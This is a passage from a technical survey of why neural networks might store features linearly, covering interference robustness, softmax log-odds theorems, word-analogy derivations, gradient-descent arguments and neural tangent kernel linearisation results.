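The slope $g'$ averages 1 over the range, so its reciprocal averages at least 1, and exactly 1 only if the slope is constant. Linear storage therefore gives the smallest average shift if all values are equally common. If some values are more common than others, a better code is steeper around those values. Digital telephone systems use such a code to preserve quiet sounds.

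This small result doesn't settle the question, because a curved $g$ still stores the feature along a single direction and only distorts its scale. It also doesn't cover readouts that remove interference, such as the ReLU in Shi and colleagues' example of two rare features in one dimension. The claim that linear codes tolerate interference best can therefore only be about storage, since nonlinear readouts can do better.

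The commenter presented the argument as a conjecture, writing "I suspect there's a mathematical proof" but adding that they didn't know where to look for one.

### Memorising and generalising

Millidge replied that the argument should hold for networks that generalise but not for networks that memorise. A memorising network can adjust the boundaries of a nonlinear code to fit each training example, and can use the nonlinearity to reduce interference. He cited modern Hopfield networks, which store a set of patterns and retrieve one from a partial or corrupted copy. He argued that a network that generalises needs a solution that varies smoothly over many inputs, so some interference between nearly orthogonal features is unavoidable.

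The commenter then quoted an article's claim that these memories can store exponentially many patterns and still recover each one from a wide range of corrupted versions. So nonlinear retrieval isn't always fragile. It works here because the correct answers are a fixed list of patterns, and the network can pull a noisy input towards the nearest one. If a text combined features in a way that no stored pattern did, such as "Christmas in July", the same mechanism might pull it towards a familiar but wrong combination. This fits Millidge's distinction, but he gave no proof or experiment for it.

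Training can also trade capacity for robustness. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) reanalyses the toy networks and finds that they mostly came close to the compression rate of an optimal code. The exceptions were settings in which training led to a very robust code that stored less than it could have. All of these networks stored features linearly by design, so the result can't show that robustness requires linear storage.

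### Compact codes and the size of their errors

Vompa compares linear storage with an even more compact code. A network could list each active feature's index and value, as computer memory does, instead of adding up directions. For 26 active features out of a million, this takes only 52 numbers. But if the indices are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring indices are a millionth apart, so an error of 0.08 moves an index by about 80,000 places, to an unrelated feature. In a linear code, small errors in the activation vector produce proportionally small errors in the readings. Vompa adds that the jumps between unrelated features make the list code very hard, though not impossible, to train with gradients.

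The code for $x$ and $y$ can fail in the same way. If $x$ is 0.5 and $y$ is 0.9, then $t$ is 0.633. Adding 0.02 to $t$ raises the decoded $y$ to 0.96 and leaves the decoded $x$ in the middle third. Adding 0.05 instead moves the decoded $x$ into the top third and drops the decoded $y$ to 0.05.

However, a nonlinear code can be both compact and robust. Suppose the network stores each index as 20 binary digits, each represented by 1 or $-1$. The 26 indices then take 520 numbers, still far fewer than 4,096, and interference of 0.2 is too small to flip any digit.

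This code is awkward to use for other reasons. A feature may appear in any of the 26 places on the list, so a straightforward readout needs a neuron for each place and another layer to combine their outputs. To add a feature, a block must first find a free place, whereas with linear storage it can just add the feature's direction to the residual stream. Robustness alone doesn't favour directions over every alternative, so the case for them also depends on their being easy to read and write.

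Linear storage doesn't stop errors from growing over many layers either. If each layer doubled an error of 0.05, it would reach 0.8 after four layers. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a mathematical study of toy models, notes that noise tends to compound. It suggests that networks may restrict themselves to simple computations on features in superposition, spread the decoding over several layers, or actively correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two theoretical designs that correct errors. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the error, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage. Both designs depend on nonlinear error correction between steps, even though features remain easy to read.

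The proportional error of a linear code can also be larger for some combinations of features. The sum of four active features with value 1 has length 2 if their directions are perpendicular but nearly 4 if they are almost parallel, so the same small fault in the decoder can do nearly twice as much damage. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, in which the potential damage increases with the correlation between the active features' directions.

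### Later theorems

Some later theorems do derive linear structure, but from assumptions other than the commenter's. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider images described by $k$ yes/no concepts. A fixed encoder turns the images into vectors, and linear readouts learn the concepts from a few combinations. Ten concepts give 1,024 combinations, but a training set might contain only 11: one starting combination and ten others that each differ from it in one concept.

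The theorem requires the readouts to classify all 1,024 combinations correctly and to assign the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. Under these conditions, and with gradient descent on the usual classification loss, each image's vector must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing different concepts must move the image's vector in perpendicular directions. The proof relies on gradient descent approaching the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Requiring the same probabilities across training sets places every training point exactly on that margin, so changing other concepts cannot move a point closer to or farther from the boundary.

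This supports the link between linear storage and generalisation that Millidge had in mind, but the theorem assumes linear readouts. Uselis and colleagues explain that without this assumption, a powerful enough readout could memorise the answer for any encoder that gives different images different vectors. Because the changes are perpendicular, there can also be no more concepts than dimensions, so the theorem excludes superposition, which is the setting of the commenter's argument.

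Real image models only partly fit the result. On three datasets, sums of one vector per concept explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models with a better fit also recognised concepts more accurately in new combinations. This correlation is encouraging, but it can't establish that linear structure caused the better generalisation.

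*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) analyses systems that solve many classification tasks based on the same hidden variables, such as an object's position. It proves that if such a system computes the correct probabilities from noisy observations and outputs them through a sigmoid-like function, its estimate of the hidden variables must be linearly decodable from its internal state. Roughly, each probability gives the estimate's distance from one task's boundary, and enough of these distances determine the estimate. The theorem assumes that the boundaries are straight in the space of hidden variables. If the boundaries are also random and there are many more tasks than hidden variables, the theorem guarantees that the system represents the variables along orthogonal directions.

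### Contributions that follow a curve

Additive storage doesn't require a single direction per feature. A more general form is

$$f(t)=\sum_i g_i\big(z_i(t)\big),$$

where $g_i$ assigns a vector to each value of feature $i$. The linear representation hypothesis requires $g_i(z)=z\,a_i$, a straight line through the origin. But blocks can add contributions to the residual stream just as easily if $g_i$ follows a smooth curve in two or more dimensions.

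Interference may distort a value less if the value is stored along a curve instead of a straight line. If stored vectors can be at most 1 long, a straight line through the origin can run from $-1$ to 1, a length of 2, while a half-circle of radius 1 has a length of about 3.14. Interference of 0.2 along the line shifts the reading by 10 per cent of its range, but along the half-circle it shifts the reading by only about 6 per cent. However, the half-circle takes up a second dimension, and recovering the exact value requires a nonlinear readout.

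Many uses of a feature don't require its exact value. If the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 3, the dot product with a unit vector towards March is 3 for March and 2.6 for February and April. A neuron with a threshold of 2.8 can detect March in one step, as long as interference changes the dot product by less than 0.2. In the image models that Uselis and colleagues examined, concepts with ordered or continuous values typically occupied up to four dimensions, and often two or fewer. Their theorem is consistent with this finding because it covers only yes/no concepts, whose two values always lie on a line.

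## Why training might produce linear features

Training may not produce linear storage even if a network would benefit from it. What a network learns depends on the loss that training reduces, the data, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights). There is a separate argument for why each of these might lead to linear features. Most of the proofs concern the loss, and they apply only to a network's last layer.

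### Log-odds at the last layer

A language model ends by giving every possible next word a score (strictly speaking, every token). The score for word $y$ is the dot product of the final activation vector $h$ with a vector $u_y$ that belongs to the word, its unembedding vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{h(x)\cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{h(x)\cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

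If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the denominators cancel. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=h(x)\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}).$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two words, which is an exactly linear function of the final activation vector. If the dot product is 2, the model gives "queen" 7.4 times the probability of "king". The log-odds are linear in every network that ends in a softmax, even an untrained one, so this linearity isn't evidence that training has organised anything.

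Training contributes through the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln P(y\mid x)$ for the word that actually comes next. Its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model that reaches this minimum must therefore reproduce the log-odds of the language itself with a linear function of $h$. Suppose these log-odds are sums of separate contributions from the features of the context:

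$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}=\sum_i z_i(x)\,s_i(y,y').$$

Then the final activation vector must be a sum as well. To see this, take $d$ pairs of words whose differences $u_y-u_{y'}$ are linearly independent, and make these differences the rows of a matrix $D$. If the vector $s_i$ lists feature $i$'s contributions to the $d$ pairs, then $D\,h(x)=\sum_i z_i(x)\,s_i$, and so

$$h(x)=\sum_i z_i(x)\,D^{-1}s_i.$$

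This is linear representation in the full sense, with $D^{-1}s_i$ as the direction of feature $i$.

The proof is short because the assumption already implies most of the conclusion. Contributions to the log-odds add up when each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other features are. For example, a French context might favour "reine" over "queen" by the same factor in a history book and in a novel. But praise for a film usually makes "good" more likely than "bad", and makes it less likely after "not", so the effects of sentiment and negation don't add.

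### Pairs of words that differ in one concept

Park and colleagues use the log-odds formula to explain when one direction can represent a whole concept. If "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are positive multiples of the same vector $g$, then $h\cdot g$ gives the log-odds of every such pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair. If French texts happened to be mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender could also pick up language, but $g$ would not.

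They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, with 27 concepts such as male to female, singular to plural and French to Spanish. For each concept, they averaged the differences over all word pairs except one, then measured how far the remaining pair's difference pointed along the average. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out differences aligned with the average much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

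A theorem gives one reason why such differences might be parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, assume that each word corresponds to a complete list of yes/no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for instance, settles royalty but not gender. Now suppose that the model's log-odds of female against male equal the same number $r$ in every context that leaves gender open, whichever pair of words expresses it. Then for each of these contexts

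$$h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})=r=h\cdot(u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}}).$$

The two differences have the same dot product with each of these activation vectors, so they are identical within the space the vectors span. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the space.

Its condition holds if all the concepts are independent of one another, but in real text they aren't. For example, whether a story is about a nurse or a general changes the odds of "she" versus "he" without determining which is used. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition restrictive, so they also offer an argument from gradient descent.

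### Angles that the loss does not fix

The loss depends on the final activation and unembedding vectors only through their dot products. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation vector by $(A^{-1})^\top$, the probabilities stay the same. But the angle between two concept directions could change from 90 degrees to 10. So the loss alone gives no reason to expect unrelated concepts to have perpendicular directions.

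Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product under which concepts that can vary freely, such as language and gender, are orthogonal. They assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its language tells us almost nothing about its gender. From this they derive a family of inner products and choose the simplest member,

$$\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}^{-1}\,v,$$

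where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using it amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space so that these vectors vary equally in every direction. Most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under this inner product, apart from groups of related ones such as verb forms.

Multiplying a concept's direction by $\mathrm{Cov}^{-1}$ also gives a steering vector. As Park and colleagues added more of the male-to-female vector after the prompt "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. In a set of test prompts, the same vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed those of "King" over "king".

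The orthogonality is less impressive than the steering. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated experiments from a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals within animals. The follow-up paper uses the same whitening on Gemma-2B, a 2,048-dimensional model. Joy and sadness came out orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Meaningless categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each also came out orthogonal. Even replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random numbers gave the same geometry.

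This happens because whitening makes the unembedding vectors of different words closer to perpendicular. If the vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make them exactly perpendicular, and any invented set of categories would pass the test. Real vocabularies are larger, but even random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of only about 0.02.

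This criticism doesn't affect the test with held-out pairs. If the word vectors were random, "queen" minus "king" would not tend to point the same way as "woman" minus "man", so the alignment must come from training. The groups of related concepts are weaker evidence, because their members share words. Suppose "walk", "walks" and "walking" had perpendicular vectors of equal length. The differences "walks" minus "walk" and "walking" minus "walk" would still have a cosine of 0.5, because "walk" appears in both.

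### What equal predictions determine

The loss leaves the angles open, but it fixes much else about the final layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that give the same probabilities for every input. The models then have the same log-odds, so if $D$ and $D'$ contain their unembedding differences for the same $d$ pairs of words,

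$$D'h'(x)=D\,h(x), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad h'(x)=(D')^{-1}D\,h(x).$$

The final activation vectors of one model are a fixed linear map of the other's, however differently their earlier layers work. The proof requires at least $d+1$ words whose unembedding vectors are varied enough, a condition language models easily meet. Results like this, about how far the data and the loss determine a representation, are called identifiability theorems.

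Real models never match perfectly, so Roeder and colleagues checked how well the result holds in practice. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and looked for linear combinations of one model's activations that correlated with combinations of another's. The correlations were much higher at the last layer than at three earlier layers. The similarity between small image models also rose with more training data or larger networks.

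*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a related theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. If a probe reads a feature in one model, an adjusted probe reads it in the others. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the two cases applies, because a linear map can also connect two models that both store an angle on a circle.

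How much the loss determines therefore depends on which property of the representation one asks about. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, a feature that has a direction still has one after an invertible linear map, but two perpendicular directions may no longer be perpendicular.

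To show that networks recover meaningful variables, and not merely the same variables as each other, we have to make assumptions about how the data are generated. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) assumes that every image has a hidden vector $z$ of length one, which records properties such as position and size. An unknown one-to-one function turns $z$ into pixels. Within class $c$, the hidden vectors cluster around a class vector $v_c$, with a probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c\cdot z}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tight the clusters are.

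If two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes their log-odds $\kappa(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z$. A classifier with the lowest possible loss has to match these log-odds, so its final weights $w_c$ must satisfy

$$(w_c-w_{c'})\cdot h(x)=\kappa\,(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z.$$

If there are enough classes and they are spread out in enough directions, the activation vector $h$ must be a linear function of $z$. The network has then undone the unknown function, even though $z$ was never a training target.

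This result builds in linearity from the start, since the assumed density makes the log-odds linear in $z$. When Reizinger and colleagues drew $z$ from a Laplace distribution instead, the share of its variance that a linear map could recover fell from 99.8 to 85.4 per cent. With very tight clusters it fell to 65.5 per cent. Recovery also fell as they added hidden dimensions, from 99.8 per cent with 5 dimensions to 97.2 with 10 and 82.1 with 20. The theorem does not limit the number of dimensions, so this decline presumably reflects imperfect training.

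Reizinger and colleagues also trained classifiers on five standard sets of images with known properties. Linear readouts of a convolutional network predicted properties such as position and size with correlations of 0.71 to 0.99. The researchers left out periodic properties such as full rotations, which a network might store along a curve. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, linear readouts of the second-to-last layer did better than chance on most of the yes/no labels that people had given the photographs. But some of these labels, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be read from the raw pixels or from an untrained network.

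The theorem gives $z$ as many dimensions as the layer has, so it doesn't explain superposition.

### The gap between last-layer theory and middle-layer findings

All these proofs use the fact that only a softmax follows the activation vector. A middle layer's vector $h_\ell$ first passes through more attention and feed-forward blocks. If $F$ stands for everything these blocks do, the log-odds are

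$$F(h_\ell)\cdot(u_y-u_{y'}),$$

and $F$ need not be linear. In principle, a network could distort $h_\ell$ with any invertible function and undo the distortion in the next step without changing a single prediction. The loss would be the same, so it can't determine whether the middle layers store features linearly.

Yet linear probes and steering vectors usually work best in the middle layers, and probes' estimates of when and where things happened improve until about halfway through the network, then level off. Lee and colleagues warn that using the theorems to justify work on these layers goes beyond what anyone has proved. Park and colleagues leave middle layers to future work.

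Because of the residual stream, training puts some direct pressure even on middle blocks to write information about the next word in a linear form. If a middle block adds a vector $a$ to the stream and this doesn't change what later blocks add, $a$ reaches the end unchanged. Apart from normalisation, it then shifts the log-odds between words $y$ and $y'$ by $a\cdot(u_y-u_{y'})$. This pressure doesn't apply to features that only later blocks use, and it doesn't explain why linear readings would get worse near the end.

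The GPT-2 comparison fits the theory, since the earlier layers, where the theorem gives no guarantee, were less similar across models. However, low similarity doesn't rule out linear features in those layers. Two models could each store sentiment along a direction even if most of their activations otherwise differed. Linear features in the middle layers need another explanation, such as being easier for the next block to read or reflecting some regularity in the data.

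### Word analogies from co-occurrence

The oldest explanation of linear features looks to the data. Jiang and colleagues cite the RAND-WALK model of Arora and colleagues (2015), in which a hidden vector $c$, roughly the current topic, drifts slowly over a sphere as a text proceeds. To see how analogies can follow, suppose that each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$ and appears with probability

$$p(w\mid c)=\frac{e^{v_w\cdot c}}{Z},$$

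where $Z$ is nearly the same for all topics. Neighbouring words share almost the same $c$. If $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere on a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, $v_w\cdot c$ is approximately normal with variance $\|v_w\|^2/d$. Averaging over $c$ then gives

$$p(w)\approx\frac{e^{\|v_w\|^2/2d}}{Z},\qquad p(w,w')\approx\frac{e^{\|v_w+v_{w'}\|^2/2d}}{Z^2}.$$

Dividing the joint probability by the two separate ones leaves only the cross term in the exponent:

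$$\ln\frac{p(w,w')}{p(w)\,p(w')}\approx\frac{v_w\cdot v_{w'}}{d}.$$

The left side is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Fitting vectors to counts of neighbouring words therefore means fitting dot products to logarithms of probabilities, much as a softmax does.

An analogy is now a statement about ratios. Suppose "he" appears eight times as often near "king" as near "queen", and also eight times as often near "man" as near "woman". Suppose "crown" is equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally common, though much rarer, near "man" and "woman". If the two ratios match in this way for every context word $x$, then

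$$(v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{queen}})\cdot v_x\approx(v_{\text{man}}-v_{\text{woman}})\cdot v_x.$$

When the context words' vectors span the space, the two differences must be approximately equal, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Under this derivation, analogies hold only as far as the ratios match. That may be why GloVe's accuracy fell from 75 per cent on one analogy test to under 30 per cent on the larger one, BATS, which covers more kinds of relation. Such tests are also demanding, because the predicted point must be closer to the right word than to any other word in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues found common directions in LLaMA-2 for concepts taken mostly from BATS, but their method only required the differences to be better aligned than random ones, so a relation can pass it and still produce many wrong analogies.

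If linear structure comes from co-occurrence, it should be clearest for words that often appear together. Lee and colleagues cite such a result from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The models had linear representations of relations whose terms often co-occur in the training text, such as a country and its capital. Merullo and colleagues found none for relations whose terms rarely co-occur, such as a company and its chief executive. This fits the explanation based on word statistics, but the two examples also differ in other ways. Chief executives change more often than capitals, and a model may not have learned the rarer facts.

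### Additive evidence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered a broader conjecture about the data in a comment on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. He suggested that natural summaries of a large system are approximately additive across its parts, as energy is in physics. For example, the energy of a gas is close to the sum of the energies of its regions, because distant regions hardly affect each other once the temperature and a few other variables are known.

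His argument divides a system into medium-sized chunks and ignores the thin gaps between them. If the chunks are independent given some summary variables, their probabilities multiply, so the log probability of the whole is the sum of the chunks' log probabilities. A log-likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about the summary variables, so this sum is enough to infer them. For example, suppose three paragraphs are independent given the language of a text, and each is 100 times as likely in French as in English. Each adds 4.6 (the natural log of 100) to the log-odds of French, for a total of 13.8. A network can compute this total by adding three vectors that point in the same direction.

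Wentworth called the approximation "very loose" and said that the mathematics wasn't ready. Even if his conclusion is right, it doesn't establish linear representation. Additivity across chunks means evidence for one feature accumulates. The linear representation hypothesis also requires the contributions of different features, such as French and tennis, to add up in one activation vector.

### What gradient descent favours

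The second theorem of Jiang and colleagues drops the condition on log-odds and relies on how gradient descent behaves. In their model, "queen" should have zero probability when the context establishes that the gender is male. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" while its direction converges.

Finding that direction is a classification problem. The difference between the two word vectors must have a positive dot product with the activation vector of the female context and a negative one with that of the male context. If the two activation vectors are fixed, gradient descent is known to turn towards the direction with the widest margin. This direction is the same for every pair of words that differs only in gender, because the two contexts are the same, so all the differences end up parallel. If training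 also adjusts the activation vectors, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the word differences also align with the difference between the two activation vectors.

The proof covers only next-word prediction from contexts that settle exactly one concept, and only the part of the loss that pushes probabilities towards zero. Every word and every context has its own freely adjustable vector, so the proof doesn't involve a neural network. Jiang and colleagues then simulated the whole problem with three to seven concepts. The differences for a given concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more, even though the concepts were not independent.

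Jiang and colleagues also found that, in LLaMA-2, the average difference between the activation vectors of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was better aligned with related word concepts, such as French to Spanish, than with unrelated ones. The cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations. They attribute this to the complexity of real language and models, and note that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

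It is also possible to prove that some networks behave like linear models early in training. Take a wide layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, followed by output weights that start at zero, and train it with squared error. After one small step of gradient descent, the output for an input $x$ is proportional to

$$\sum_n y_n\,K(x,x_n),$$

where $y_n$ is the target for training input $x_n$, and $K$ is the average product of the neurons' outputs for the two inputs. For inputs of length one with cosine $\rho$, this average works out as

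$$K\propto 1+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\rho+\tfrac12\rho^2+\dots$$

Random inputs in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, which makes the linear term 0.157 and the squared term 0.005. Since $\rho$ is the dot product $x\cdot x_n$, the output is close to a constant plus a linear function of $x$. The same reasoning applies to later steps as long as the hidden weights have barely moved. It fails if the inputs are very similar to each other, or if there are so many that the small nonlinear terms add up.

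But this proof concerns the output as a function of the input, which is the kind of linearity that Millidge rejected for trained networks. A linear model can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, so a network has to leave this phase to do anything interesting, and the proof doesn't show how it will store features afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions a finding that language models make concepts related to trustworthiness linearly separable early in pretraining, but this finding concerns hidden features rather than the output and could have many other causes.

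Millidge suggested less formally in his post that gradient descent struggles to learn strongly nonlinear functions because the optimisation problem is poorly conditioned, meaning that the loss has much higher curvature in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the step size must stay below 0.02 to avoid overshooting in the steep direction. The error in the shallow direction then shrinks by less than 2 per cent per step, and reducing it to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 230 steps. Millidge also pointed out that popular nonlinear functions such as the ReLU are almost linear.

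Millidge later developed this into a selection argument, which he considered highly speculative. A large network contains an enormous number of overlapping subsets of weights. In a few of them, by luck, the optimization problem is smooth and nearly convex, so gradient descent makes progress. It makes almost none in the rest, which contribute little more than noise. On this view, trained networks look linear because gradient descent could not have found any other kind of solution. Millidge conceded that the idea explains known facts, such as why many weights can be removed from a trained network, without clearly predicting new ones.

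Easy optimisation does not guarantee linear features, because a loss can be smooth and convex in the weights while the features lie on curves. For example, if a frozen layer outputs the cosine and sine of an angle, fitting a linear readout with squared error is a convex problem, even though the layer stores the angle on a circle. Gradient descent can also produce circular features itself, as it did when it arranged the months in a circle in the Wikipedia network of Prieto and colleagues.

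## How nearly linear networks are in their weights

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge also lists small weight changes during training as a possible cause of near-linearity. He noted that larger networks end training closer to their starting weights, so a first-order Taylor expansion around those weights describes them better. Theorems support this idea, but they treat the output as a function of the weights, and the networks that fit them best learn no new features.

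### Why the error shrinks with width

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function and $\theta$ contains all the weights $u_i$ and $w_i$. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps a sum of many random terms at a moderate size. If training moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

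$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between the two settings. The last term is the error of the linear approximation.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks Is an Emerging Property*, give a short proof that this error is small in wide networks. Each neuron has its own weights, so $H$ has no entries that mix the weights of two neurons, and the error is a sum of separate contributions. If $\beta$ bounds the curvature of a single neuron and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the weights of neuron $i$, then

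$$\left|\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta\right|\le\frac{\beta}{2\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\Delta_i\|^2=\frac{\beta\,\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sqrt m}.$$

The linear term can stay the same size as the network gets wider, even while the error shrinks. Suppose the weights move a total distance of 1, spread evenly over $m$ neurons, so that each neuron's weights move by $1/\sqrt m$. If every neuron moves in the direction that raises the output, each adds about $1/m$ to the linear term and about $1/(m\sqrt m)$ to the error. Summed over all the neurons, the linear term is about 1 and the error is about $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons, the error is roughly a hundredth of the linear change.

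In deeper networks, neurons in the same layer share the weights of the layers below. The proof still works in the limit of infinite width, because the gradients of these neurons become perpendicular and the neurons behave as if they were independent.

The result holds only within a fixed distance of $\theta_0$. Doubling every weight of a ReLU network makes the expansion inaccurate at any width, as in the earlier two-unit example. But doubling moves the weights a distance proportional to $\sqrt m$, far outside the region the theorem covers.

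### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the output for a training input $x'$ is too high by $e$, and gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the squared error. The weights change by $-\eta\,e\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, the output for another input $x$ then changes by $-\eta\,e\,K(x,x')$, with

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

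This dot product is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much training on $x'$ affects the output for $x$.

If the Taylor expansion stays exact throughout training, the gradients and the kernel never change. The network is then a linear regression whose inputs are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, one per weight. The random starting weights determine these inputs for each $x$, and training only adjusts the coefficients that combine them. Such a network can't develop an ear detector to help tell dogs from horses, because it can only make better use of what its random neurons already respond to.

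Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, in the infinite-width limit, training changes each weight and each hidden activation by a vanishing amount, but these changes add up to a substantial change in the output. A linear probe on a hidden layer would therefore find the same features after training as before.

### How closely real networks follow the expansion

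Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained networks alongside their linearised versions. One was a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearised version throughout training. In fully connected networks, the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearised version was roughly proportional to the number of training examples and inversely proportional to the width. They suggested that surprisingly many realistic networks may work in this nearly linear regime.

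These experiments used small learning rates, and their results may not carry over to larger datasets, because a network trained on ten times as many examples would need about ten times the width to stay equally close to its expansion. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, adds that the limiting kernel stays constant only under a weight scaling that practitioners rarely use.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used that scaling, which favours the theory, and still found a large difference. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and measured how its test error fell with the number of training images $n$. The error was roughly proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$, so a larger $\gamma$ means that the error falls faster as training images are added.

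| Model | Exponent $\gamma$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Its infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Its own kernel at the start of training | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network resembled its initial linearisation for only about the first half of a pass through the data. After that, its kernel kept improving through most of training. Vyas and colleagues also froze kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images. The kernel from the 64,000-image network was more accurate, but both had exponents of only about 0.1. However, a kernel from a network trained on all the available data performed about as well as that network when refitted to the same data. The trained network therefore has a good linear description, but one has to train the network to find it.

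Increasing the width did not close the gap at practical sizes. Networks with 16 channels and networks with 1,024 channels both had exponents of about 0.28. With a fixed amount of data, networks eventually approached the infinite-width kernel as they became very wide, but their accuracy got worse. Vyas and colleagues tested only two-class image problems and do not claim that the same happens on all data. Their results are compatible with the theory, which requires the width to be much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in practice it is usually much smaller.

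A commenter cited this paper against Millidge, who agreed that the kernel explanation was "bad in its specifics" but still found it useful at a very coarse level.

### Expanding again during training

A single expansion may fail over the whole of training even if many short ones succeed. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, linearise each training step separately and add up the changes:

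$$f(x;\theta_T)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

They tested this on a small network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The sum was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single expansion, and its error was negligible at small learning rates.

We can learn little about neural networks in particular from this accuracy, because every smooth function is nearly linear over short enough steps. For example, $\theta^2$ goes from 1 to 9 as $\theta$ goes from 1 to 3. A single linear expansion at $\theta = 1$ gives a final value of 5, but twenty expansions, one for every step of 0.1, give 8.8.

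In *Understanding Sparse Feature Updates in Deep Networks using Iterative Linearisation*, Goldwaser and Ge (2022) trained a linearised network for a fixed number of steps, put the resulting weights into the real network, and linearised it again around those weights. On CIFAR-10, linearising only once every five million steps gave 81.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 per cent for ordinary training. Across their experiments, 8 to 12 linearisations were enough to nearly match ordinary training, which updates the gradients hundreds of thousands of times.

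Those few updates mattered, since networks that kept their first expansion improved more slowly with additional data. Their timing also mattered. In a test where each linearised network fitted the training data completely before the next expansion, accuracy was 61.3 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for ordinary training. Linear probes on the hidden layers also improved more slowly when updates were rare, and levelled off at a lower accuracy. The results come mostly from single runs of fairly small image networks, so they may not carry over to transformers.

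### Averages and straight paths

If a network's output were linear in its weights everywhere, we could average any two good networks. The usual losses are convex functions of the output, so the loss of the averaged network could not exceed the average of the two losses. A network with two neurons shows how badly this can fail. Let its output be

$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x.$$

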